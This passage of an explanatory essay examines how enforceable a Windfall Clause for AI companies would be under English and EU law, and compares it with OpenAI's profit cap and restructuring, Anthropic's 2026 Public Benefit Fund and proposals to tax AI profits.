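Even a distributor that wins in court may recover very little. Bridge planned to study the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions, starting with England, where Google DeepMind is based. Before he shelved the project in 2023, he concluded that English law has a "remedies problem".

If the company had already reported windfall profits and refused to pay, the distributor could easily prove its loss. Proving it would be harder if the company broke the contract earlier, for instance by selling its technology in bad faith. English courts award damages for losses that both sides could have foreseen as reasonably likely when they made the contract. When a loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chance that it would have occurred, but awards nothing if that chance is "remote speculation". A judge who doubted that any company could earn 1% of world output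 might value the distributor's claim at zero. The distributor would do better if the case came to trial after the windfall had arrived, because a court can sometimes assess damages at a later date.

The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. An English court will not grant it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise. It may also refuse because the clause is a promise to pay money, for which damages are normally enough. And it will not make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so such a buyer would keep the technology and all the profits from it. To get the technology back, the distributor would have to prove that the buyer knew the sale would undermine the pledge.

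These gaps could make breaking the promise profitable, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose the company in the 2060 example, which owes $488 billion a year, sells its technology early in a way that leaves the profits with its shareholders. The distributor has a 30% chance of recovering the full amount for a given year, and the lawsuit costs the company $10 billion. Breaking the promise then costs the company $156 billion on average, $332 billion less than keeping it. Keeping it would be cheaper only if the chance of recovery were above about 98%. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the reaction of employees and governments, which would have to cost it hundreds of billions of dollars a year to change the result.

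Higher damages would deter the company, but at a 30% chance of enforcement they would have to reach about $1.6 trillion, more than three times the debt. An English court would probably strike out such a penalty, as it would any that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest.

American companies may be in a somewhat better position. Common-law countries have similar rules on damages, but American law reads a duty of good faith into business contracts. English courts rarely do this and often interpret even an explicit duty narrowly, as Bridge explains in *England & Wales & Windfalls*. He advises companies outside England not to choose English law for the contract, and English companies to look for a better law abroad.

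### Repairing the contract

One proposed solution is for a panel of experts, instead of a judge, to decide how likely a windfall was and how much the distributor had lost. Courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree so widely about the pace of AI that the result would depend heavily on who was chosen. The company would also know more about its own technology than the experts, and could break the contract when their estimate was too low.

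The two sides could also state in the contract that a windfall is a real prospect, which might prevent the company from later calling it speculation. Bridge thought English courts would more likely than not reject such a statement as a disguised penalty. It could also cause trouble at signing, because directors justify the clause by arguing that it will probably cost very little. A statement that the chance is small but real might satisfy both needs, although a small chance would also mean small damages.

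Payment in shares looks more promising. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere, because money is a poor substitute for them. Shares received at signing would also help protect the distributor if the company sold a business unit. If the company handed out the buyer's shares as a dividend, the distributor could receive some too, provided its own shares carried that right. If the distributor had to wait for a windfall before receiving any shares, it would get nothing from such a sale.

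An English company normally needs the votes of 75% of its shareholders to create a new class of shares. Bridge notes that this would be easy at DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of it. But shares in DeepMind would offer little protection if Alphabet could move the technology to another subsidiary, so the contract would have to bind Alphabet as well.

Bridge also recommends specific prohibitions that can be enforced without proving bad faith. For example, the company might have to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging its technology for another company's shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the sale, which is much easier than undoing it. The company would have to accept some outside scrutiny of its deals, and a day is very little time to value an AI system.

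### When competitors sign together

A company worried about its rivals might sign only if they did too, and this could break competition law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine this under European Union law, which applies to any company that does business there. A promise from one company to an independent charitable trust is not an agreement between competitors, so the clause itself raises no immediate problem. But a side agreement between competitors to all sign the clause, even an informal one, could be unlawful from the day they make it if it led them to produce less to stay below the threshold.

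Hua and Belfield consider the antitrust risk low. A regulator would need solid evidence that the companies were likely to hold back, and under a formula with brackets they would always keep part of any extra profit. The safest course is to have no side agreement. Yet a company would want one if it feared losing investors to its rivals, and Bova and colleagues' race model works only if every competitor signs. AI companies already worry that working together on safety will attract antitrust investigations, according to Lawfare.

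Hua and Belfield favour publicity because investors might come to see a windfall payment as a sign of social responsibility. Bridge advises signatories to stay quiet because, under British law, a public announcement can count as coordination if it makes a company's future conduct more predictable to its competitors. Companies that followed his advice would lose much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile. The distributor also could not offer publicity in exchange for the pledge, though it could offer a small payment instead.

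Bridge thinks a violation is unlikely and suggests asking the UK's Competition and Markets Authority for its free, non-binding opinion in advance. But if the authority found a violation, the agreement would be void, and a successful company might welcome that. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, so a company with $10 trillion in revenue would pay at most $1 trillion. If the company had owed $488 billion a year under the agreement, it would recover the fine in just over two years.

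## What AI companies have adopted, and how it compares

O'Keefe and colleagues say a Windfall Clause might do some good even if it never paid out. Many developers and officials have said that AI should benefit everyone, and signing would turn that sentiment into a specific commitment. Campaigners would have a concrete demand to make of other companies, and each new signatory would make it more awkward for the rest to refuse. Signing early would also settle the terms while the stakes are low.

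Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. The words had no legal force, and critics accuse the company of abandoning them (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A contract should be more convincing, but only if the company expects it to be enforced. Economists call a signal costly when an insincere sender would find it too expensive to fake. A Windfall Clause is cheaper for a company that doubts it will have to pay. In the 2060 example, a company that fully intends to pay faces an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. A company that privately thinks the distributor has a 30% chance of collecting faces about $324 million and earns the same goodwill.

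Critics of corporate ethics programmes use the term "ethics washing" for promises that improve a company's image without changing its conduct. A signatory could cite the clause to argue against a proposed tax or safety law. The promise might also make sincere managers behave worse through what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done something good sometimes feel freer to do something questionable. An executive who has pledged half of a future fortune to humanity may find it easier to justify racing for that fortune. However, the research on moral licensing mostly concerns individuals making small choices, so it is weak evidence about company boards.

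### Five questions to ask of a pledge

A pledge is harder to dismiss as publicity if it clearly states what triggers payment, how much the company owes, who receives the money, who can sue if the company doesn't pay, and who can change the terms. The table compares the Windfall Clause on these points with arrangements at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. None of the companies' arrangements is a Windfall Clause.

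| | Windfall Clause (proposed 2020) | OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | Anthropic's fund (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Annual profit above 0.1% of GWP | Investors reach their maximum return | None for the main stake; a large rise in the share price for the rest | Stockholder approval; growth in the company's value for any further shares |
| Amount | 1% to 50% of the profit in each bracket | Everything above the cap | About 26% of the company at the outset, plus a warrant | 5% of shares, and possibly more |
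| Recipient | An outside distributor | OpenAI's nonprofit | The same nonprofit | A subsidiary of Anthropic; final recipients undecided |
| Who can sue | The distributor | The nonprofit, or a state attorney general on behalf of the charity | The same | No outside recipient yet |
| Who can change the terms | The company and the distributor together | OpenAI and its investors, under the attorneys general's supervision | OpenAI and its foundation, under the same supervision | Largely Anthropic's board, on what it has announced |

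### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. The cap was announced almost a year before O'Keefe and his co-authors published their report, so it is a precedent for the Windfall Clause rather than a result of it.

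An enormously successful company would have given up far more under the cap than under the clause. Once investors had received their maximum, every further dollar would go to the nonprofit, whereas the clause never takes more than 50 cents of any dollar. But until then the nonprofit might get nothing, even if the company was very profitable.

In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. This only partly explains the change, because if competition kept profits modest, investors would never reach the cap and would have little reason to want it removed. OpenAI also needed capital, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring. Ordinary shares are also easier to sell to the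 public, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably much worse in the extreme case that the cap and the Windfall Clause were designed for. Suppose that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that the nonprofit had no other claim on the profits. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $260 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would get $2.6 trillion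 from the stake, plus whatever the warrant added. The two arrangements are equal at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion.

Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, OpenAI had to negotiate with both before it restructured. Under their conditions, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. Most of these conditions concern control and safety, not how much money the foundation gives away.

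A foundation also has to spend its wealth before anyone else benefits. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $1 billion to expanding its grantmaking (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). That is less than 1% of what its stake was worth at the restructuring.

OpenAI's profit cap is a worrying precedent for anyone drafting a Windfall Clause because it lasted only six years. OpenAI adopted the cap early, when it cost investors little, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend, but replaced it before it had produced any windfall for the nonprofit. A Windfall Clause would be harder to rewrite because an independent distributor would have to agree, whereas most of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the company's board.

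### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, shortly before first selling shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could then add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, the initial 5% would be worth about $48 billion.

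Anthropic would currently owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, so even with no costs its profit would fall well short of the $115 billion at which payments would start.

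The formula for increasing the fund's share can be read in two ways. If each step is 50% above the previous level, a company that grows to ten times the baseline passes five steps, and the fund's share could reach 15%. If each step adds half of the original baseline, the same growth passes 18 steps, and the share could reach 41%. Either way, the board can choose to add nothing, so only the first 5% is a commitment.

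A fixed shareholding would yield more than the clause until profits become enormous. The table shows the annual profit at which the clause and a stake of a given size would yield the same amount. It assumes a GWP of $115 trillion, ignores taxes and attributes all profits to shareholders in proportion to their shares.

| Stake | Profit at which the clause takes as much | As a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
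| 5% (Anthropic's initial commitment) | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% |
| 15% (after five further steps) | $4.4 trillion | 3.8% |
| 26% (OpenAI Foundation in 2025) | $15.3 trillion | 13.3% |

Another advantage of shares is that their price already reflects the chance of a windfall, so the holder can sell some early and does not have to sue for payment decades later. Anthropic also announced the fund before its public offering, which closed on 20 November with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement helps investors "know what they're buying".

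These advantages depend on someone outside the company getting the shares. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still indirectly owns the shares it has committed until the LLC gives them away. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, a company would owe money to an independent distributor with a reason to collect it.

Anthropic chose an LLC for its flexibility. The fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and the company's example is workers harmed by AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an ordinary American charity could not make such payments to individuals. An LLC could therefore do something close to what O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted for people who lose their jobs.

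The same flexibility lets the fund delay giving money away. A private foundation with a $48 billion endowment would have to distribute at least 5% of it, or $2.4 billion, each year, but an LLC has no minimum and has to disclose less. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, which gives it some reason to pass them on. The company has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations and promised more details about the fund's governance. For now, Mittendorf considers the announcement more a statement of intent than an act. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control".

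The board ultimately controls the fund. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can generally elect a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Ortutay explains that, in practice, the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself and the other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

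The founders would therefore have considerable influence over whether the fund grows and whom it helps. This resembles Larks's worry that a pledge could give executives control over money that would otherwise belong to shareholders. The founders have also promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will serve the public good in total, so most of that must come from outside the new fund.

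Members of the public would have little recourse if the fund did nothing. Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, but it gives the intended beneficiaries no such right. Public benefit status could still help a company keep a pledge. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations and refuse to sell valuable technology to a buyer not bound by the clause.

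### Other promises to share the gains

Musk has made a simpler promise. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), he said that in 2027 he would give every child in America one share of SpaceX, his rocket company, which also develops AI. The recipients are clear and would own the shares themselves. But the gift would grow with the company's profits only through the value of that one share, and children in other countries would get nothing.

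In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a broader scheme, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. The scheme would be closer to a Windfall Clause if companies donated shares to the fund. If the fund bought shares at the market price, the companies would give up nothing, and the public would gain only if the shares later did well.

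An international pledge would also need a recipient for the money. The Future of Life Institute has supported the Windfall Trust, a project that aims to build a universal safety net for people who lose their work to AI. It shares its name with the trust for all humanity that O'Keefe and his co-authors sketched. Such a body could in principle be the independent distributor that Anthropic's fund lacks.

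### Taxing the profits instead

Some people would rather have governments tax a windfall. A tax would bind every company, not only volunteers, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but they defend the clause as something people can pursue now, because it needs the agreement of individual companies rather than political majorities. Because the money could cross borders, countries might also be less likely to fight over the gains. The clause could give way to a tax once the combined burden on a company passed a reasonable limit.

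At the full 21% rate, the existing American corporate tax would take more than the clause unless a company's profits exceeded about 11% of GWP. The company in the 2060 example would owe $1.05 trillion in tax on its $5 trillion of profit, more than twice the $488 billion due under the clause. Real tax bills are often lower because companies use deductions and book profits abroad. But the clause's advantage clearly lies in where the money goes, since the tax funds the US government and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

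These figures also make it harder to write a clause that lets companies deduct taxes from what they owe under it. If the company in the 2060 example could deduct its ordinary corporate tax, it would pay the distributor nothing. The clause would have to limit the deduction to new taxes with a similar purpose, ideally ones that also helped people abroad.

Larks accused O'Keefe and his co-authors of equivocating about whether the pledge would reduce taxes. They tell companies that signing would lower their political risk, and they argue that spreading the money widely would reduce popular pressure for drastic responses. They tell people who prefer taxes that the clause leaves taxation open and might even encourage governments to consider it. If the pledge prevents a tax, some of the money it raises replaces public revenue, but if it doesn't, companies lose one of their best reasons to sign.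 The two claims are compatible only if the clause would prevent badly designed taxes or seizure while leaving room for better taxes, and a company can hardly count on that when it signs.

By 2026 politicians were considering much larger transfers than the clause would have required. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving a 50% stake in AI companies to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) links the proposal to growing public discontent with AI. Altman met Sanders to discuss public ownership, according to Fortune (2026). A 50% stake would claim more than the clause at every level of profit, since the clause would take 46.8% even from a company that earned all of world output. But an American fund would presumably benefit Americans first, and investors who had lost half their holdings might fear losing the rest.

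That fear matters less if AI makes growth easy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the main challenge might then be sharing the benefits with everyone rather than encouraging growth, according to Fortune. If he is right, an AI tax could be worthwhile even if it slowed investment somewhat, which would weaken Larks's economic objection to both taxes and the Windfall Clause. Governments would still have to decide how much of the revenue to send abroad.
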